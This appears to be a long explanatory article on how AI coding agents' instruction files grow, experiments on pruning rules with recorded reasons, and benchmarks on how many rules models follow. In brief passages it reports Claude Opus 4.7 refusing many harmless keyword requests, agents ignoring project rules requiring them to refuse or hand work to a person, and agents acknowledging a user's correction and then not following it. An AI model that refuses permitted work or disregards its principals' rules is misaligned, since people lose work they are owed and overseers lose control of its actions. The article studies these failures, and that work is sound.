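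Many files hardly change. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 `AGENTS.md` files had never changed since their creation. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, 40.4% of files had only one recorded edit. But in Zarzycki's October 2026 census of popular, active projects, 81.8% had edited their instructions after creating them. Steady growth is therefore a pattern among files that people or agents keep editing.

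### How much of this text agents wrote

All these histories mix human and machine authorship. Zarzycki found coding agents' signatures on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files, and 17.7% of projects' instructions began in a commit with such a signature. Not every tool leaves a signature, so agents probably contributed to more. But an agent may also have committed text that a person dictated. Of the 99 developers Cai and colleagues surveyed, 71 said they generate rules with AI and then refine them.

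Chakrabarti's hazard estimates don't separate rules written by people from those written by agents, so they don't give the deletion rate for self-written rules. An agent ought to forget more abruptly than a developer, who may remember a complaint for weeks, because the agent's next session has only what the last one saved. If the theory is right, an agent without notes on its reasons should be even more reluctant than a person to delete rules, but no one has tested this on edit histories.

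### Recording the reason in a comment

Chakrabarti's experiments are closer to the ticket agent's situation, because models wrote all the rules. They also test the theory directly. If lists grow because reasons disappear, saving the reasons should stop the growth.

The test needed tasks for which the shortest adequate list was known. Chakrabarti made them from IFEval, a benchmark of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write exactly four paragraphs". He hid the requirements and left only a vague description of the task. One model, the maintainer, then had to work out the missing rules over many rounds. In each round:

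1. A second model, the executor, does the task under the current list of rules.
2. A program checks two of the hidden requirements and reports any failure in general terms. It might report that the word count is off, without giving the right number.
3. A fresh maintainer, with no memory of earlier rounds, adds or deletes rules. It can't reword them.

In the version with comments, the maintainer also attaches a note to every rule it adds. Later maintainers read the notes, but the program strips them out before the executor sees the list. A note in this format for the ticket agent might read:

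```
Run only the tests for the folder you changed.
# r1 | hypothesis: the full suite is too slow to run after each
#      edit because it takes forty minutes
#    | for: "blocked the shared test machine" since r1
#    | refuted if: the full suite finishes in five minutes
```

The longest run covered 51 rounds on 184 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. Excess size is how much longer the final list was than the reference list, which averaged 2.2 rules.

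| What the maintainer could read beside each rule | Final number of rules | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | +147.9% | 42.6% |
| Reasons saved by earlier maintainers | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

The comments removed nearly all the excess without reducing the number of requirements met. Maintainers without comments also made unprompted mass rewrites about three times as often as those with comments.

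In a shorter set of runs, with 15 rounds on 64 tasks, Chakrabarti tested whether the content of the comments mattered, measuring excess against a trimmed reference list of 1.8 rules. The excess was 56.0% without comments and 12.7% with them. It was 35.9% when maintainers wrote comments that later maintainers couldn't read, so writing down a reason helped somewhat even when nobody read it afterward. When maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks, the excess vanished, but the lists met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than with the right comments. Irrelevant comments can evidently make a list shorter and worse, so length alone is a poor measure of how well a list is maintained.

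The format of the notes also mattered. When maintainers wrote free-form notes about their strategy, the lists grew as much as they did with no notes. Chakrabarti chose the structured format after trying five other designs, one of which kept lists short partly by leaving 17.9% of them empty.

The lists grew longer when stronger models maintained them. Without comments, the final list was 1.7 times as long as the reference with Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.1 times with Claude Sonnet 5 and 6.7 times with Claude Opus 5. Comments helped Opus 5 the most, raising the share of requirements it met by 8.3 points. They also slowed the growth of its lists considerably, but the lists still ended up about 3.2 times as long as the reference after only 15 rounds.

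In six-round tests on programming conventions and real users' requests, maintainers with comments also produced shorter lists than versions of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet that Chakrabarti had adapted to binding rules. The commented lists met a similar or larger share of the requirements. On the programming tasks, though, they were a third shorter than the reference partly because they were missing rules, and they met only 35.7% of the requirements.

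The same doubt applies to the main result. The maintainers' lists met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 22.2% for an empty list and 85.6% for the reference rules, so the maintainers had learned only about a third of what they could have. Their lists were also much shorter than the median real file, which has 39 instructions. The requirements never changed, and frequent checks exposed a bad deletion quickly. In real use, a ban on charging real payment cards might go untested for months, and a maintainer could delete it without seeing any harm.

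### The test on real projects

Chakrabarti also tested comments on long files from 11 real projects that each later did a mass rewrite of the file. Claude Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the rewrite and wrote a comment giving the reason for each rule. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file, once with these comments and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 37 tasks from the projects' later history under each version of the file, and two other models scored its work against the rules in the project's rewritten file.

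| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Applicable rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by Sonnet 5 without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by Sonnet 5 with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With comments, Sonnet 5 deleted almost three times as many rules, and the executor followed a larger share of the rules that the judges scored. Chakrabarti reports a 17.7% improvement in instruction-following, but this is a relative figure, and the difference was less than seven percentage points. The gain over the original, unpruned file was only 2.1 points.

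The project's own rewritten file contained exactly the rules that the judges were scoring and little else. Yet the executor followed fewer of those rules with it than with the original file, which was four times as long. If surplus rules were the main problem, the short file should have done best. Chakrabarti suspects the rewrites cut rules that were still needed. The test can't settle the question because it covered only 11 projects, used a single round of pruning and relied on reasons reconstructed in hindsight.

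A recorded reason can also be wrong, or look outdated when it isn't. Chakrabarti therefore advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from automatic pruning.

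## How many rules a model can follow at once

The median instruction file in Chakrabarti's histories held 39 instructions, and one file in ten reached 131. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time, the formula p^n gives it about a 68% chance of following all 39 rules and about a 27% chance of following all 131. To follow all 39 in nine jobs out of ten, the model would have to follow each one 99.7% of the time.

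The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which affects the result. Suppose the model breaks each of the 39 rules in 1% of jobs. If no two failures occur in the same job, 39% of jobs contain a failure and the model follows every rule in the other 61%. If all the failures occur in the same 1% of jobs, it follows every rule in 99%. Assuming independence gives 68%, which is close to the worst case.

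Researchers have measured p and how failures cluster, mostly with short rules that they or their software wrote for the experiments, so p may be different for rules that agents write themselves.

### Testing the formula with ten rules

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the formula directly. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, gives a model a task, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and adds one to ten requirements on wording, length, layout, letter case or punctuation. A program checks every answer. The requirements come from IFEval, which Chakrabarti also used. Harada and colleagues kept 15 of them, dropping those that were hard to combine or that models rarely met even alone, and put only compatible ones in the same prompt.

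They then compared two ways of estimating how often a model follows all the rules at once. The first multiplies the model's success rates when it gets each rule alone. The second multiplies its success rates for the same rules when all of them are in the prompt. The table shows each method's average error over six models.

| Where the success rates came from | Error with 5 rules | Error with 10 rules |
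|---|---|---|
| Each rule alone | 21 points | 34 points |
| Each rule together with the others | 4 points | 2 points |

The formula works well, but only if p is measured with the same number of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this experiment, reports that GPT-4o followed a rule 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when it was one of ten. With p at 94%, the formula predicts that the model would follow all ten rules 54% of the time. With p at 85%, it predicts 20%, close to the observed 21%.

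Extra rules can make every rule less reliable while failures at any given load remain independent. Suppose the ticket agent writes 100 reports under ten rules. Fifteen get the decimals wrong, fifteen get the clock format wrong, and about two get both wrong, as chance would predict. Under forty rules, thirty get the decimals wrong, thirty get the clock format wrong, and nine get both wrong. Each rule now fails twice as often, so p, which describes how common failures are at a given load, has changed. But at both loads, a report with a decimal mistake is no more likely than any other to get the clock format wrong.

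The decline can differ greatly from rule to rule. In a companion test on programming style, when the only rule was a maximum line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five more rules, the rates fell to 20% for Gemini and 2% for Claude. One of the added rules required a licence notice, so the models also had more lines to keep within the limit.

Harada and colleagues also tried to predict compliance from the number of rules alone. When predicting compliance with ten rules, a statistical model fitted to lists of up to nine was off by 3 points on average, while one fitted to lists of up to five was off by 15. Estimates for 39 rules based on tests of ten are therefore suspect.

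### From 500 keywords to 5,000

For a long time the best-known evidence on longer lists was IFScale, a benchmark from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). The model writes a business report, and each rule takes the simplest possible form, naming one word that the report must contain. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten. A program counts how many of the words appear, so the result is per-rule compliance.

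The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. The models declined in three different ways:

- Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem in text before answering, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped more steeply.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell early and levelled off at a low score, between 7% and 15% for models of this type.

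When the list of words was short, the models were about as likely to leave a word out as to use the wrong form of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With long lists, they mostly left words out. Given a list of 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 for every one it used in the wrong form.

An item's position in the list also affected how often models missed it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was close to one for short lists, peaked for lists of around 150 to 200 words, and then fell. By 300 words, the models were missing items throughout the list. Moving an important rule to the top may therefore help most when the list is of middling length.

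These results describe old models. In May 2026, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a rerun by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications and published its code and data. Arize first repeated the original test on three of the 2025 models and got similar curves, within 3 points for short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they failed.

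GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. The other models ran into trouble in different ways:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. It also refused many requests outright. Arize suspects that a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words, since the refusals became rarer after it removed the dangerous-sounding ones.
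- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

The keyword result only weakly supports Arize's conclusion that a file with 2,000 instructions will probably work. Even at 99% inclusion, a report with 5,000 required words lacks about 50 of them, so hardly any report would be complete if the omissions were spread evenly across reports. Arize also cautions that it measured only whether reports included named items, which it regards as a proxy for following other instructions.

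### Mixed requirements on one short text

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested much shorter lists of much more varied rules. Her benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 kinds of rule, and each prompt combines one to twelve of them. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, has no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checks each requirement, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

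Vasileva's conclusion that reliable performance ends at five or six rules describes only the strongest models. GPT-5.5 first dropped below a 50% pass rate at seven rules and Claude Opus 4.7 at six, but 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Per-rule compliance also fell as rules were added. Averaged over the models, it was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

where k is the number of rules. Each extra rule thus cut the success rate of all the rules by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight rules, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points.

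Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. Models avoided a single forbidden word in 90% of all checks and included a set of required words in 80%. They produced an exact number of sentences almost every time when that was the only rule, but only 54% of the time across all prompts. Models had the most trouble with requirements they had to track throughout the text. They often missed narrowly, for example by writing 48 words instead of the required 50, which counts as a failure here.

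Pairs of rules rarely failed together. Vasileva measured this with the correlation φ, which is 0 if two failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average was 0.067. Pairs that depended on the same feature of the text had the highest values, around 0.5. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on the sentence count.

Small correlations can still add up. When given six rules, GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of them, so the formula predicts that 40% of its answers would follow all six. At least half did, so its failures must have clustered to some extent, perhaps because some combinations of rules are much harder than others, or because a refusal breaks many rules at once. Independence failed far more badly on a different kind of task in an earlier version of the study, which Vasileva presented at the ICML conference in 2026. Models had to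 choose objects in a picture that met several conditions, and φ was 0.89 because a model that misread the picture got nearly everything wrong.

Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan its answer first had no consistent effect. Having the model check and revise its own text raised GPT-5.5's threshold from seven rules to eight. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 try five times raised its threshold from three to five. The largest gain from retries for Opus 4.6 was 22 points, whereas independent attempts would have given 54, because a model that fails a prompt tends to fail it again. An instruction to "try again until every rule is met" would therefore probably give the ticket agent only limited help.

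Some of the measured failures come from output limits and have little to do with rules. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it finishes the answer. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, the model moved from tenth place to second.

### What happens between 10 rules and 80

A typical instruction file has more rules than Vasileva's twelve and fewer than Arize's thousands. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) covers this range in the first experiment of a benchmark called VeyraBench. Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence, and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words.

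With ten rules, the share of perfect essays ranged from 59% (Qwen 27B) to 94% (Claude Sonnet 5). With 40, the best result was 31%, from Gemini Flash. With 80, no model got above 2%, and with 120 or more, no essays were perfect.

Sonnet 5's all-rules rate fell from 93.8% at ten rules to 23.8% at 40. If p had stayed constant, the rate at 40 rules would have been 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, so p must have fallen quickly. The last column gives the value of p that would produce the observed rate if failures were independent.

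| Number of rules | All-rules rate if p stayed constant | Observed all-rules rate | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 88.0% | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 77.4% | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 59.9% | 0.0% | Below about 95% |

A small drop in p, from 99.4% to 96.5%, accounts for most of the collapse at 40 rules, and someone looking at individual rules might not notice the drop.

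Eliav warns that the mix of rules changes as the list grows. The five fixed rules are harder than the rules about words, and they make up half of a ten-rule list but only an eighth of a 40-rule list. This change can't explain the result. Even if all of Sonnet 5's failures at ten rules came from the five rules about words, a 40-rule list has 35 such rules, seven times as many. If the failure rate per rule stayed constant, Sonnet 5 would follow the whole list 64% of the time (0.938⁷), far more than the observed 24%.

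Kutomanov raises a more serious objection to ManyIFEval, IFScale and VeyraBench: the model may break rules because the essay has become harder to write, not because it has lost track of them. Every required word has to fit into the same text within the same word limit, so each new rule leaves fewer acceptable essays, even when the rules are compatible.

Kutomanov's own test avoids the problem. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, such as "lamp" with "river", so obeying one rule can't make another harder to obey. In 642,430 individual replacements by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the success rate still fell as the list grew. Kutomanov defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules at which it gets a given share of replacements right. With the share set at 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 or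 38 rules, but it dropped to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

Kutomanov's test shows that a longer list of rules can reduce p without making the task itself harder, and that the limit depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. The exact capacity matters little now, because Kutomanov measured only one model, and it is old.

Eliav also varied how the rules were presented and found no format that was reliably best. Bullet lists with headings, plain text, continuous prose and tables usually gave similar per-rule compliance. Qwen 35B did better with plain text than with markdown bullets, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables at 40 or more rules, often because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of the essay.

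Placement mattered at least as much, and the better place depended on the model. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message, where Claude Code puts `CLAUDE.md`, raised Claude Haiku's score by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1. It lowered Gemini Flash's score by 8.7 points and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's.

### How the limit can be both seven and 5,000

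The Constraint Saturation Evaluation also tested all four of the newer models that Arize tested, so the choice of models can't explain why the two results differ so much.

| Model | Keywords included (Arize) | Mixed rules followed, out of 12 (Vasileva) | Mixed rules at which under half of answers were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of 5,000 | 53.0% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all, up to 5,000 | 17.9% | 4 |
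| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 | 37.2% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Just over half of 2,000 | 11.6% | 3 |

Part of the gap comes from using different measures. Arize reports the share of keywords that appear, while the limits of seven mixed rules and 80 essay rules refer to perfect answers. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would score about 95% on Arize's measure, but it would produce a perfect answer, which Eliav's measure requires, less than 2% of the time.

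The choice of measure explains only part of the difference. Measured per rule, GPT-5.5 followed 99% of 5,000 keyword rules but 53% of 12 mixed ones. The remaining difference probably comes from what the rules require. A model can satisfy a keyword rule anywhere in a long report, and that rule stays satisfied as the model adds sentences for other keywords. Rules such as limits on sentence count or word length all apply to the whole text, so a sentence added to satisfy one can break another.

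Eliav's essays fall in between. Most of the rules concern single words, as in IFScale, but word bans apply to the whole essay, and the word-count range limits how much the model can add.

The tests also assume that someone has checked that the rules can all be followed together. For lists of twelve rules, Vasileva's software rejected about 98% of random combinations because they contained a contradiction. Her rules are unusually strict, so ordinary instructions should clash much less often, but nobody screens an accumulated list this way. If two rules that apply to the same job contradict each other, all-rules compliance for that job is zero, however capable the model is.

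So a single number for how many rules a model can follow means little. For the ticket agent, counting the rules that apply to the same piece of output would be more useful. The 150-word limit, the list of changed files, the two decimal places and the 24-hour clock can all apply to one report, so those four rules may cause more trouble than 40 that each concern a different file. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably have higher limits on all of them.

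### Rules that apply only sometimes

In every test so far except Kutomanov's, all the rules apply to every answer, but saved lessons are often conditional, like the ticket agent's advice about seat maps. Harada and colleagues say they left out if/then rules, and Vasileva leaves conditional rules to later work.

*Test, then Route* (2026) breaks a conditional instruction into a test on the input, an action if the test succeeds, and another if it fails. A model can therefore misjudge whether the rule applies, or judge correctly and then fail to carry out the action. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) makes judging whether a rule applies a separate step, in which a model sees the rule's condition but not its action. If it saw the action, it might select the rule because the action sounds useful, even though the condition doesn't hold.

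The formula needs a small change to cover such rules. Let q be the chance that a rule applies to a given job. The rule then causes a failure with probability q(1 − p), and all-rules compliance for n independent rules is

(1 − q(1 − p))^n

Suppose each of 39 rules applies to one job in ten, and the model follows 90% of the rules that apply. It would then follow every applicable rule in 0.99³⁹, or about 68%, of jobs. If all 39 rules applied to every job, that figure would be under 2%. Tests using rules that always apply can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model fully complies with a list of conditional rules.

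This calculation leaves out rules that the model applies when it shouldn't. If the model wrongly applies a rule in 1% of the jobs that don't call for it, the chance of failure per rule rises from 1% to 1.9%, and the chance of following every rule falls from 68% to 47%. Most rules don't apply to a given job, so this 1% error rate causes almost as many failures as the model's 10% failure rate on rules that do apply. The counting tests can't detect this kind of error because their rules always apply.

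### Compliance with working instructions

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an agent's real situation. It tested eight models on 217 programming tasks in three coding agents, with instructions from system prompts, project files, tool descriptions, users and sometimes saved memory. Each task had about 33 checks on average. Checks for conditional instructions counted only if the condition arose.

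On average, models passed 80% to 86% of checks, but they passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Three language models judged compliance, so these figures could be too high. In ManyIFEval, GPT-4o judged 66% of the answers that had to follow ten rules to be perfect, while a program checking the same answers found that 21% were.

Even so, 28% is far more than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of checks, and 33 independent checks at that rate would all pass in about 0.6% of tasks. If only half the checks applied, the figure would still be under 10%. Differences in difficulty between the rules of one task don't explain this, because for a given average pass rate, unequal rates make the chance of passing every check smaller. Failures must cluster in certain tasks, leaving others with none. Which coding agent did better could also depend on the measure. Opus 4.5 passed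 more individual checks in Kilo than in Claude Code, 89% against 84%, but it completed fewer tasks without a failure, 20% against 28%.

A constant p also describes real instruction files poorly. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that most violations in such files come from a group of instructions that agents practically never follow. Suppose a file has 39 rules, and the agent always follows 38 of them and never follows the last. Average compliance is 97.4%, so the formula predicts perfect compliance in 36% of jobs, but the true figure is zero. Shortening the file would help only if it removed that rule.

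Such a rule can fail even when it isn't part of a long list. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the policies that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. Without help, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Reminders and quotations from the policy made most of them more likely to disclose that they were AI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate reached 77% with a quotation. The agents did worse on rules that required restraint. Compliance with a rule to refuse the work stayed near zero in every condition, and no agent ever handed the work over to a person when the rules required it, though that last result rests on only nine or ten runs per agent. The ticket agent's ban on sending email without approval also requires restraint, and the number of rules around it would be a poor guide to whether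 the agent will obey.

*TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections into lasting rules, is the closest match to the ticket agent's own notes. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of the applicable preferences without any rules and 55.0% with the full list loaded. With only the rules relevant to the task, they met 54.0%, so removing the irrelevant ones didn't help. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then finished the work without following it.

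## Whether a longer list weakens the most important instructions

In the *TellOnce* tests, loading every saved rule instead of only the relevant ones did no measurable harm on average. But that average could hide a loss on the most important rules. For example, the ticket agent might follow its ban on charging real payment cards less reliably when the list has grown from ten rules to a hundred and the agent has spent hours reading code since loading it.

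People who worry that a longer list weakens important instructions often merge three claims: that any added text weakens an instruction, that an instruction in the middle of a long text has less effect than one at either end, and that an instruction fades as the session goes on. If length is the problem, the developer should shorten the list. If position is the problem, moving the important instruction to the top would be enough. If the instruction fades with time, a reminder partway through the session would help more than either change.

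### The attention argument

The case for an effect of length comes from the way language models combine information. For each new token, a model draws on the earlier ones through many "attention heads". Each head gives every earlier token a score s for relevance, then converts the scores into weights:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so any weight given to a new token is taken from the others. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) notes that softmax always gives a new token some weight, however irrelevant it is.

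Suppose, for simplicity, that the ban is a single token and its attention score is 5 higher than every other token's. Because e^5 is about 148, it gets as much weight as 148 other tokens. Among 1,000 other tokens, its weight is 148/1,148, or about 13%. Among 10,000, it is 148/10,148, or about 1.5%.

| Other tokens in the context | Weight of the ban with a lead of 5 | Lead needed to keep a weight of 13% |
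|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 9.6 |

*Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) states the result as a theorem: if the number of relevant tokens stays fixed while the text grows, their combined weight shrinks, even if they score higher than the rest on average. But *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a modified formula that widens the gap in scores as the text grows, by multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the text's length.

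The formula also applies equally to rules and other text. Opening a 5,000-token source file dilutes the ban as much as adding 5,000 tokens of new rules with the same scores. New rules dilute the ban more if they score highly too. If 100 of the 10,000 other tokens also had a lead of 5, the ban's weight would fall from 1.5% to 0.6%.

Measured dilution can be much milder than this. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six models that screen text for unsafe content. As harmless filler lengthened the text from 250 tokens to 32,000, the average weight on a short unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. A fixed lead of 5 would have cut it by a factor of about 80. When the filler was copies of the unsafe passage, the weight on unsafe text rose, so the dilution came from competing text rather than length itself.

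Attention weight also doesn't show whether a model will follow an instruction. In the example, a token with 1.5% of the weight still has 148 times as much as any other token. One head that reliably picks out the ban may be enough for the model to obey it, even if the average weight over all heads is tiny. Tokens can also have high weight without carrying relevant meaning. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes "attention sinks", the first few tokens of a text, which absorb spare weight. The attention argument is a reason to look for weaker compliance in long contexts, but only a test of behaviour can establish that it occurs.

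### Growing the file from 25 lines to 500

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports such a test across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Each `CLAUDE.md` told the agent to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked each function for the comment. In sessions without the instruction, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added it.

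McMillan varied four features of the files. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project.

| What McMillan varied | Functions with the marker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | Evidence for no effect, about 10 to 1 |
| Position: five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | No effect detected |
| Layout: one file, two files, or two plus others in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | No effect detected |
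| Contradicting instruction: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% | Evidence for no effect, about 19 to 1 |

The odds in the last column come from a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to find one. It found evidence of no effect only for length and contradiction. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the instruction at the bottom of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to nearly 12 points. McMillan argues that the design also rules out position and layout effects larger than about 6 points, which seems too strong given that range.

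The contradicting instruction in `AGENTS.md` was to keep function bodies clean and put comments only above them. McMillan made sure Claude Code loaded it. But it was a general style preference that contradicted a specific order with a stated reason, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when two equally specific rules conflict.

The finding on length doesn't fit well with Anthropic's advice that Claude follows concise instructions more consistently. But the files stayed small compared with everything else an agent reads. A 250-line file held two or three thousand tokens, so the longest had perhaps 5,000, about as much as one large source file. Most of the filler, which imitated ordinary project notes, was presumably unrelated to how to begin a function. In Eliav's essay experiment, by contrast, every added rule applied to the same short text, and compliance fell quickly. A list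 may therefore grow safely as long as few of its rules apply to any one piece of work.

A single trivial marker is also a narrow test. Agents included it in about 64% of functions, even though it was easy to understand and didn't get in the way of the work. That rate makes the marker good for detecting small changes, but it is unlike most of the real rules that Voria et al. checked, which agents followed either always or never. The task affected compliance more than any feature of the files did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked a sidebar.

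Rules about manner also work differently. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a chatbot that guided people's reflection in two studies. The chatbot responded to rules with countable targets, such as a limit on length, but an instruction that appeared in only one study's prompt changed nothing. McMillan's experiment also excluded notes that agents write for themselves, and it didn't test a prohibition like the ban on charging cards, which matters only rarely.

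### Early, middle or late

McMillan traces research on position to fact-finding experiments by Nelson Liu and colleagues, first published in 2023, in which models answered questions from a set of documents. The models did best when the relevant document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy by position is U-shaped.

For instructions, the pattern is less consistent. McMillan found no sign of a U-shape, though 250 lines may be too short to produce one. The 2025 keyword tests found more errors late in the list, mainly for lists of medium length. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models Python problems with five rules on matters such as line length and documentation. Models followed the first rule most reliably when all five came in one prompt, but the last when the rules came one at a time and the model revised its code after each. A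 U-shape appeared on one of the two sets of problems, even though the prompts were only a few hundred tokens long.

In the revision test, each revision can break a rule that the code already satisfied. The last rule may have an advantage mainly because no revision follows it, rather than because of attention. A saved list that loads all at once at the start of a session is more like the single prompt, where the first rule did best.

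Compliance may depend on how an instruction reaches the model as well as on its position in the list. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared instructions in the system prompt, in the user's message, at the tool layer, and repeated in several places. Over 192 sessions, placement explained about 9% of the variation in compliance, and the content of the instruction had about four times as much effect. Compliance was 26% at the tool layer and 55% elsewhere. This could affect the ticket agent's topic files, which the agent reads through a tool. Moving the ban on charging cards to the top of `CLAUDE.md` takes little effort, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain.

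### Inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens

Problems are easier to find at lengths far beyond 500 lines. In the second VeyraBench experiment, Eliav filled the context with descriptions of invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, then asked models for details such as the name of a particular star. Because the names were new, no model could know the answers from training. The text ranged from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

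Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models answered between 98% and 100% of the recall questions correctly in every format. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the format, and no format was best throughout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% correctly when the descriptions were in plain text and 82% to 87% in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed above 90%.

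Models increasingly declined to answer as the text grew longer. When a question contained a false claim about something in the text, Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero at the shortest length to 90% at 128,000 tokens, and Sonnet 5's reached 79% at 512,000. Eliav also asked for missing facts 5,760 times and never got a fabricated answer.

These tests measured recall of facts. A question about a star names what the model has to find, but a request for a sales report doesn't mention the rule about the 24-hour clock. Good recall at 64,000 tokens therefore shows that the model can still use the text, but not that it will apply a rule at the right moment without a cue.

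*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) includes a task in which an agent collects exam details from emails and a course website and enters them into a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of information in the environment grows.

| Model | Tasks completed at 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 | At 128,000 | At 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
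| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Zeng and colleagues report that agents often forgot earlier instructions as the context grew. But agents also explored less, altered facts and reasoned less well, and the scores don't separate these failures. Larger environments also contain more courses and emails to process, which makes the job longer. At 256,000 tokens, the text exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so the test software cut off the oldest part. The tested models date from late 2025, and several current ones accept a million tokens. The drop in scores is evidence that long jobs are harder, but it doesn't measure how quickly agents stop following a rule.

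### Decline within a session

Apart from the difference between tasks, the largest effect McMillan reports is that the odds of including the marker fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance of 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions, as the odds went from 2.33 (0.7/0.3) to 1.31 (2.33 × 0.944¹⁰).

The actual decline was less steady than that calculation assumes. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when it reworked the sidebar, but showed no overall decline when it added a login system. In sessions where the agent omitted the marker at least once, the median first omission came at the fourth function. The agent still added the marker to 55% of the functions that followed, so it had not simply lost the rule.

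The kind of code also changed as the work went on. In the dashboard task, compliance in files for interface components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the last ones, while compliance in files for whole pages stayed high. Something about the late components may make the marker easier to omit, in which case the number of functions isn't the cause. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test it. The decline appeared again in a larger project and with Claude Opus 4.6, but finding the cause would require a new experiment that varies the order of the work.

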